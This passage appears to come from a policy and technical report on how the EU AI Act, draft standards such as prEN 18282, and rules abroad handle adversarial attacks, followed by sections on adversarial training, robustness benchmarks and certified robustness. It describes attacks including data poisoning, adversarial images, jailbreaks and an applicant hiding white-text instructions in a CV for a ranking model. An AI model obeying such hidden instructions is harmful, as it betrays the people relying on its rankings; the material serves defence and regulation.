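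Read literally, this requirement would keep most image classifiers off the market, since researchers have known for more than a decade that such models can be fooled. The law avoids this by applying it on the basis of the manufacturer's cybersecurity risk assessment. Recital 51 states that for high-risk AI systems, this assessment should take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

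The law therefore covers adversarial examples, but only through the risk assessment. None of the essential requirements deals with them specifically, and a manufacturer could easily overlook them. Manufacturers' usual tools compare a product's components with public databases of known flaws in particular versions of software. Those databases don't record flaws like a model's general sensitivity to altered inputs, so a manufacturer could get a clean result without testing its model against attacks.

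The law applies more readily to poisoning. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, and a downloaded model is arguably such a component. The requirement to protect integrity also covers attacks that alter a model file after installation.

### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company that wants to sell one must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a list of the software components, and evidence of processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. The law doesn't mention machine-learning attacks and, like the Cyber Resilience Act, assumes that manufacturers can patch vulnerabilities. The FDA named data poisoning,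 model evasion and model theft in draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency can ask about these attacks when it reviews a device, so manufacturers have a practical reason to test for them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare and lending, need a risk management plan. The Act does not name any machine-learning attacks, such as poisoning or evasion, so developers must decide whether to include them among the risks.

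China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to offer a "safe, stable and continuous" service. Their rules on training data cover lawful sources and quality, but no article mentions poisoning, jailbreaks or any other machine-learning attack. However, the measures make providers responsible for the content their models generate. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot and obtains banned material, the provider has to stop the output and correct the model, for example by retraining it. Chinese providers therefore have a strong legal reason to defend against jailbreaks.

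## What do the technical standards ask for?

A standard can prescribe a process, such as testing the model against relevant attacks and recording what happens, or a result, such as correctly classifying at least 60% of a specified set of images under a specified attack. An official could check the result by running the same attack on the same images. Article 15 gives no figures, so providers are looking to the standards to learn how much resistance is enough.

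The main standard on attacks against AI is prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard of May 2026. It is meant to support paragraph 5 of Article 15 and covers only weaknesses specific to AI, not ordinary IT security such as protecting servers and passwords. A provider who followed the finished standard would therefore still need another way to show that the rest of the system is secure.

### From circumstances to measures

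CEN-CENELEC sets out the provider's work as a sequence of steps, with a clause for each. A provider might be a company whose software ranks CVs with a language model and regularly retrains the model on recruiters' past choices.

The company first describes what the software is for, how it runs and which assets need protection (clause 6). A binding annex covers assets specific to AI. The company then looks for vulnerabilities (clause 7), such as the model's inability to distinguish a CV's content from instructions, and for threats that could exploit them (clause 8), such as an applicant who hides a command in white text. Next, it determines which risks are relevant and which it can accept (clause 9). The results feed into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act already requires. Finally, the company selects measures (clause 10), tests them (clause 11) and documents the whole process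 (clause 12).

Each step depends on the one before. If the company doesn't recognise the retraining as a vulnerability, it has no reason to list poisoned recruiter choices as a threat, guard against them or test for them. Its documents could be complete and consistent and still not cover the problem. Clauses 7 and 8 each have a section on the vulnerabilities and threats within their scope, which should make such gaps less likely.

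Some of the draft's definitions could also mislead providers. It defines "circumstances" as short-term conditions and "environment" as long-term ones, although Article 15 uses "circumstances" for both. A provider who took the definition literally might leave out a permanent condition, such as anyone on the internet being able to upload a CV.

The draft also has two definitions of risk. One comes from the AI Act and covers any harm. The other, for cybersecurity risk, covers loss or disruption, and a note to it refers to harm to "an organization". An applicant who manipulates the ranking does almost no harm to the software company but may push an honest applicant off the shortlist. A company that used only the second definition could rate this risk as negligible.

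The European Commission has already rejected one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, partly because of its approach to risk. The Commission had examined this international standard on managing AI within an organisation as a possible way to meet the Act's quality management requirement. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said it had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their aims and their concepts of risk.

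### Five kinds of attack and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 covers each of the five items listed in Article 15, from data poisoning to model flaws, under the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. That makes 25 sections in about eleven pages, or less than half a page each.

The exam software that a printed shirt can fool shows how the five measures might differ. The provider could try to prevent the attack by training the model on images of such patterns. It could detect an attack by looking for objects that vanish from one video frame to the next, and respond by sending the recording to a human invigilator. To resolve the problem, it could retrain the model on the pattern that fooled it. The draft defines control as limiting the consequences of attacks over time so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable risk. Here that might mean requiring a human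 spot check before the software clears any student.

The techniques available are uneven across the grid. After the model is retrained, the student can look for another shirt, so "resolve" means much less here than it does for ordinary software. Confidentiality attacks are also hard to resolve, because once an attacker has extracted a patient's record from a model, the provider can stop further leaks but can't get the record back.

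The grid does not include prompt injection, though the draft defines its direct and indirect forms. Clause 10.6 covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, in about a page and without the five headings. This clause may matter more to the CV-ranking company than most of the grid's 25 cells.

The draft's definition of direct injection is also relevant to whether Article 15 covers jailbreaks by paying customers. The definition would include customers who enter crafted instructions, because it doesn't require the attacker to lack permission to use the system. Elsewhere, however, the draft describes its aim as resilience against "unauthorized third parties", the same phrase that makes it unclear whether the Act covers these customers.

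### Tests, criteria and exceptions

Clause 11 covers testing for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm, as well as red-team tests that combine several methods. It also covers which lifecycle events call for testing. For adversarial attacks, it has separate headings on choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and deciding what to assume the attacker knows. This assumption can greatly change the test results.

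According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Two clauses have headings that suggest such criteria, "Required outcomes" (5.3) and "Acceptance criteria" (11.9). Each is less than a page long and applies to all kinds of attack and AI system.

The introduction contains four principles for interpreting the standard, and two of them weaken the promise of objective criteria. Principle 3 states that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all risks and that there is no guarantee against all possible attacks.

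Principle 4 is hard to object to, and there is a good reason for Principle 3 too, since companies that build on large language models couldn't follow a standard that demanded techniques that don't exist for those models. But the provider makes the first judgement about what is attainable, and has an interest in the answer. If the Commission accepts the standard with Principle 3 intact, a provider could arguably use a measure that the standard doesn't describe and still gain the presumption of conformity. An authority could dispute the provider's reasons, but would start from the presumption that the system complies.

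The principles' legal weight is also unclear. The drafting rules for European and international standards do not allow requirements in an introduction, yet this one includes an instruction to apply the whole document in line with its principles. CEN-CENELEC could remove the doubt by moving Principle 3 into a numbered clause and saying who decides what is attainable.

### What the Commission will check

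CEN-CENELEC took comments on the draft standard until July 2026 (15 July in Germany). The draft's entry in the Serbian catalogue shows no step after comments closed, and in October the European Parliament's timeline still listed the standard as in development.

Officials from the AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre, will assess the final text using a checklist that the European Commission has described. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in a way others can verify. Its requirements must concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

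Principle 3 fits this checklist badly. What is reasonably attainable depends on a company's staff and computing budget, so a start-up with two engineers and a company the size of Google could reach different answers about the same model. The provider's choice of how much knowledge to assume the attacker has could also fail the arbitrariness test, unless clause 11 specifies how to make that choice.

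About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fit together. The May 2026 version of prEN 18282 came out 15 months later, so its drafters had time to respond.

If the Commission finds a finished standard inadequate, it can refuse to cite it in the Official Journal and write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but was prepared to reconsider if the standards fell short. It might also issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delays. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard even after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

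### The draft on accuracy and robustness

A different draft covers resistance to errors and faults, which is what Nolte and colleagues take robustness in the Act to mean. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, and dates its edition of the draft January 2027. CEN-CENELEC allowed about two months for comments on prEN 18282. On the same schedule, comments on prEN 18229-2 would close around March 2027, nine months before the duties begin for hiring, credit and other Annex III systems.

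According to an earlier project description from DIN, the standard was to contain "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to every sector, and a method for adapting them to particular users, fields or applications. A general requirement might be to choose a metric that reflects the harm an error causes. A lender and a hospital would then each use the method to choose their own metric and the minimum acceptable score. If the final text keeps this design, it will leave providers to set the figures themselves.

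The division into parts also seems unsettled. DIN's current summary of Part 2 describes a standard on transparency, which doesn't match the part's title. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in StandICT.eu's EU-funded standards database, also lists Part 2 as "Transparency". According to DIN, work on a separate Part 4 on accuracy began on 4 August 2026. The committee has probably rearranged the parts and left old text in some of the records. A provider planning its tests can't yet be sure which document will contain the accuracy requirements. The draft had also moved slowly before August. The Serbian standards body, ISS, records that an earlier round of comments closed on 6 January 2026 and that the draft completed its committee stage on 5 May.

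### The first standard to take effect

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. It was the first standard cited there under the AI Act. If prEN 18282 also takes about three months from adoption to citation, CEN-CENELEC would have to adopt it by the end of August 2027 for it to take effect before the duties begin on 2 December.

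CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its own work. For instance, it might specify who approves a model for release and what happens when a customer reports a fault.

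A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, as the European Commission noted in its 2025 request for the standards. EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company that followed it fully, with a signed test report for every release, would have good evidence of compliance with Article 17, but its evidence for Article 15 would be poor if its model failed most of its attack tests.

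EN 18286 also shows that the Commission will accept a standard about processes, even though its checklist favours requirements on the product. This is probably because Article 17 regulates how the provider organises its work. Article 15 requires the AI system itself to be accurate, robust and secure, so a standard that prescribed only procedures would fit that article less well.

### ETSI and ISO

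ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, first published its baseline for AI security as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It sets out 13 principles for the lifecycle of an AI system, from design to disposal. Developers should, for example, assess threats, keep track of their assets, test before release and monitor the system in use. The principles prescribe a process but set no minimum level of resistance to attack. ETSI then began turning the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. The draft, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), was open for comment from 25 September to 24 November 2025. Following ETSI's text currently brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI.

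ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guide to security threats against AI systems. It was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282, which adapts its definition of data poisoning. Because ISO/IEC 27090 contains guidance rather than requirements, a provider can use it to build a threat list but can't be certified as meeting it.

ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, comes closest to a measurable result. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists Part 2 as a methodology for using formal methods, the techniques used in formal verification. The user states a property, such as "no change of up to 4/255 alters the classification of this image", and a program tries to prove it. If the program succeeds for 700 of 1,000 test images, anyone with the same model and images can check that figure. But the user decides how large a change to consider and how many proofs are enough.

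| Standard | What it prescribes | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | A process, with tests and acceptance criteria | Draft, no presumption yet |
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | General requirements and a method for adapting them | Draft, no presumption yet |
| EN 18286, quality management | A process | Cited in October 2026 |
| TS 104 223 and EN 304 223, AI security | A process | No presumption |
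| ISO/IEC 27090, security threats | Guidance | No presumption |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods | A way to measure, without a pass mark | No presumption |

A European standard could make ISO's method compulsory by listing it among its "normative references", the other documents that users must apply. The draft of prEN 18282 lists none, so a provider could choose formal methods for its tests, but the draft's references don't oblige it to.

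### The case for processes

According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the advantage of a standard like EN 18286 is that it turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor can check whether a company assessed its threats, ran its tests and acted on the results. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped write EN 18286 and regards it as a stronger safeguard against unsafe AI.

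The introduction to prEN 18282 makes the more technical argument that how well a measure works depends on the data, the model's architecture, the scale of the system and where it operates. For example, a limit of 4/255 on changes to pixel values makes sense for a scan but not for the text of a CV. Any fixed pass mark would also quickly become outdated as attacks improve.

These are good reasons not to impose one figure on every high-risk system, but weaker reasons for having no figures at all. A standard could require each provider to set a minimum for its own system before testing, explain it and keep the system off the market if it falls short. Without such a rule, two makers of similar scan classifiers could follow the same process and end up with very different levels of protection. One might test against a white-box attacker, find that the model classifies 30% of the attacked scans correctly,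 and add a human check. The other might assume an attacker limited to 100 queries, measure 85% and do nothing more. The two results wouldn't be comparable just because both makers followed the same process.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, calls the standards from CEN and CENELEC's AI committee "procedure- and documentation-oriented". It suggests that the Commission use its power to write common specifications, and that a new benchmarking institute address questions the committee avoids or answers badly. This institute could produce the measurements that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage, though it would need to constantly update the attacks in its cybersecurity tests.

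### Who writes the standards

Critics also object to how the standards are made. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that, before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle handle may become, but it is partly a political question how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject when someone attacks it. Critics doubt that a private committee should answer that question.

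*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found the standards bodies "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".

The European Commission replied that the work needs technical and industrial expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is only modest evidence of balance, because a headcount doesn't show who drafts the standards, and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed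 each expert.

The process became less open in another respect in October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the AI standards projects asked for the usual consensus procedure back. Their objection carries some weight because the Commission itself values standards for reflecting a consensus of industry and society. But restoring the full procedure would probably have delayed the standards further.

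Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

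The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. She still wants the Commission to be more open, and two days later published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). For prEN 18282, minutes would show who proposed letting providers justify alternatives when techniques are "not reasonably attainable", and whether anyone objected.

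## How much protection does adversarial training give?

The draft standards leave providers to choose their own defences. Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples, as Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026). Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017. Developers also train language models on attacks, but the most systematic measurements of this defence are for image classifiers.

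### One training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small even after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as a set limit allows:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and ε is the limit on the change δ. The inner part finds the permitted change that produces the highest loss for each image. E averages these losses over all images, and the outer part chooses the parameters that minimise this average.

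In practice, developers approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a limit of 8/255, or eight grey levels, and ten attack steps of two levels each. One training step then works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of images and adds a small random change to each, within the limit.
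2. It runs the ten attack steps, keeping every pixel value within eight levels of the original.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels.

A pixel value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random change puts it at 125 and the gradient points towards a brighter value, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the program reduces to 128.

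The training program computes a new attack for each batch because the model has changed since the last one. Adversarial training depends on this attack being strong. Sometimes training produces a model whose gradients no longer guide the attack to inputs the model gets wrong, even though such inputs still exist. This fault is called gradient masking. The model then appears robust, but a different kind of attack can still fool it.

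### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers usually check for such faults with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

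*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published defences and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The public leaderboard RobustBench now uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models.

Developers can adapt a defence to a fixed test, deliberately or not, which weakens the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of images, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and tries to show the lowest robust accuracy known for each model.

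### The best results so far

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ships and horses, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the top RobustBench entries in Bunzel's July 2026 analysis. It also includes AdvXL, a larger ImageNet model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

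| Images | Limit (maximum norm) | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Top RobustBench entry | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Top RobustBench entry | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The top adversarially trained model misclassifies 64 of 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 247 if someone attacks all 1,000. The best ordinary model misclassifies only 5 of the unaltered images, but a white-box attacker can usually fool an ordinary model on almost every image. Adversarial training therefore prevents about three quarters of the errors such an attacker could cause. This is a large improvement, but a system that fails on a quarter of attacked inputs still needs other protection.

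Making models bigger is unlikely to close the gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that level with 2024 methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time.

The researchers also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would label only about 90% of all attacked images correctly. In the remaining roughly 10%, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that a standard shouldn't demand 100% accuracy on this test, because some of the "errors" are reasonable answers.

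### The accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate the model would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel's VanillaBench addresses this gap for 186 robust models from RobustBench. He subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each robust model. He repeated this with several ordinary models, including the best on record, the median, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

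| Images and limit | Robust models | Mean loss against the best ordinary model | Mean loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

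The last column is the better guide to how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a different architecture from the adversarially trained ones. It is only approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one. The accuracies of the ordinary models also come from different papers with different training methods.

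The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 architectures matched exactly, and an earlier experiment supports it. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same three networks. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80% to 83%, and adversarial training gave accuracies about ten points lower.

The loss of clean accuracy has been shrinking. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. AdvXL, which is not in VanillaBench, reaches 83.9%, slightly above the median ordinary model's 82.6%. However, it was trained on more than a billion images, and an ordinary model trained on the same images would probably be even more accurate.

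### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. In a simplified version, each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong clue and 100 weak ones. The strong clue points to the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.3 for class +1 and −0.3 for class −1.

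A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the sum of all 100 gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.6 turns +0.3 into −0.3, so the sum gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong clue, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack. To be robust, the model has to give up almost five percentage points of clean accuracy.

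The same trade-off may apply to image classifiers. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who attributed the trade-off to features that help a model classify ordinary images but that small changes can easily disturb.

Even unlimited data may not remove the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training of one simplified type of model causes a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with infinitely many examples, except in a special case.

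Preetum Nakkiran argued instead that the problem is that classifiers are too simple, and that more complex ones could be both accurate and robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) support this view in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They consider two classes and a classifier that can draw any boundary between them. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the robust boundary stays close to the boundary that is best without attacks. For an attack limit ε, the distance between the two is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the best boundary is smooth.

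This result is less reassuring for a provider than it sounds. It limits how far the boundary moves, but there may still be many errors if many inputs lie near the boundary. The version for finite data also needs an enormous number of examples to guarantee the result. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and a limit of 8/255, that number has thousands of digits.

The AdvXL experiments suggest that more resources can improve both clean and robust accuracy, but that a provider with a fixed budget still has to trade one against the other. When Wang and colleagues increased model size, data and training length together, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% and robust accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. When they changed only the strength of the attack in the final training stage, from one step to three, robust accuracy rose by 1.9 points and clean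 accuracy fell by 2.0.

### What the conflict means for compliance

Article 15 doesn't specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for protection against attacks, or the reverse. The answer depends partly on how often attacks occur.

Suppose a provider is choosing between the top CIFAR-10 model and an ordinary model with 96% clean accuracy, which is typical of VanillaBench's architecture-matched comparisons. Assume also that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, the expected errors per 1,000 inputs are:

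- ordinary model: 40 + 960p
- robust model: 64 + 183p

The adversarially trained model makes fewer errors than an ordinary model only if attackers alter more than about 3% of the inputs. The threshold rises to about 7% when the comparison is with the best ordinary model, which is correct on 99.5% of unaltered inputs.

A provider could still have good reason to choose the robust model when attacks are rarer, because an attacker can pick the errors that do the most damage. For a security scanner, missing one deliberately disguised knife may matter more than 24 false alarms. But for a tool that looks for tumours in hospital scans, which few people could alter, losing several points of accuracy could harm more patients than the attacks the robust model would prevent. The provider might then do better to keep the more accurate model and protect the images with access controls.

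The risk assessment under Article 9 is the natural place for this comparison. A proper comparison requires the provider to train or find a version of its model without adversarial training, as Bunzel recommends for research papers. Otherwise the provider can't tell an official how much accuracy its customers have lost in exchange for the protection.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

Adversarial training prepares a model for a particular set of changes to its input, and the protection can largely disappear outside that set. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests models against an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Five CIFAR-10 models trained against small changes to the whole image classified 3.1% to 8.5% of images correctly when the attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, four robust models classified 4.0%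 to 26.4% correctly when the attacker could change 50 of the 50,176 pixels.

Training against attacks on a few pixels helps. One CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 58% accuracy under the same 20-pixel attack. But a provider can't train against every attack, and models that resist one type may fail against another. When Talluri tested leading models under several norms, he found a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case robustness. He also cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the type.

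Larger models seem to cope better with unfamiliar attacks. AdvXL was trained only against changes limited by the maximum norm, yet its robust accuracy was 70.4% against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 2, compared with 56.2% for the previous best model. When the sum of the absolute changes was limited instead, its robust accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

The results for changes to a few pixels suggest that training against faint changes would offer little protection against stickers on road signs or printed patterns on shirts. The comparison isn't exact, because a sticker's pixels lie next to each other and the sticker has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. A provider would need to train the model on images with simulated stickers, then test it with real ones in front of a camera.

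For tabular data such as credit applications, the usual limits make little sense. Allowing every field to change by 3% of its range would let an attacker alter a date of birth that the bank checks against a passport, but would forbid changing "existing loans" from two to none. The developer has to define the permitted changes field by field, according to what an applicant can falsify. Many credit models are collections of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the training attack has to find harmful changes another way.

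Even with a well-designed attack, adversarial training can't solve part of this problem. An applicant who hides two loans may submit the same form as an honest applicant with none, and no training can teach the model to tell identical forms apart. The lender can tell the applicants apart by checking for loans with a credit agency.

Adversarial training also does not make a model classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but each pair had to average 50% because people always chose one model's label or the other's. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that were not used to generate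 the images, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### What the training costs

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also benefit from more data. The group's best CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million artificial images, although the original training set has only 50,000. Training it took more than 10²¹ operations, even though the task is only to sort tiny images into ten classes.

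Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for AdvXL by training it first on very small images with a one- or two-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. The largest version still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model. Without these shortcuts, it would have taken about 20 times as much as it did.

A small provider can avoid much of this expense by downloading one of the more than 80 robust models on RobustBench. It would then have to adapt the model to its own task, test whether it is still robust, and check it for model poisoning. If even that were too expensive, the provider might argue under prEN 18282 that adversarial training is "not reasonably attainable" and use another measure.

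## What can certified robustness guarantee?

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no change within a stated size can alter the answer. *LiST* (2026) explains that this is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. The true figure may be higher because some inputs are safe without having been proved so. The robust accuracy that a tester measures by attacking the model is an upper bound.

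A provider could find this useful years after the conformity assessment, because a certified figure stays valid when someone publishes a new attack.

### Computing bounds through a network

One way to get a proof is to run a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a tiny network computes the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, subtracts the difference from the sum, and answers "yes" if the result exceeds 0.25. An input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. The sum then lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the difference lies between 0 and 0.4. The result is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is too low to prove that the answer stays "yes".

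In fact the result is always 2x₂, which can't fall below 0.4. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest sum with the largest difference, and no single input produces both. A program can tighten it by splitting the range of x₁ into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6. The lower bound is then 0.3 in each half, which completes the proof. This method, called branch and bound, can in principle settle every case for common types of network, but the number of pieces may double with each split.

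Researchers compare such programs in an annual competition. Each case consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 programs. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on five sets of cases.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
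|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks, because in some cases the attacker could change only one pixel. The transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winner couldn't decide 77 cases with a limit of 1/255. The designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets had also removed the easiest cases, so the shares for those sets aren't typical of ordinary images.

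The programs can also be wrong. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13, including one for the winner. Another program reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the designers had filtered out images that a strong attack could fool, so this set would rarely expose a faulty proof. The organisers eventually want each program to output a proof that other software can check, and an auditor should want the same.

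Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The best such network in the competition report has a clean accuracy of 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at a limit of 2/255. At 8/255, the figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Limiting a network's sensitivity

A faster kind of proof relies on a network whose output can't change quickly. The Lipschitz constant K is the most that the output can change per unit of Euclidean change in the input. If a network with two classes produces a score f(x) and chooses the class by its sign, an attacker has to push the score to zero to change the answer. The answer is therefore safe within the radius

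R = |f(x)| / K

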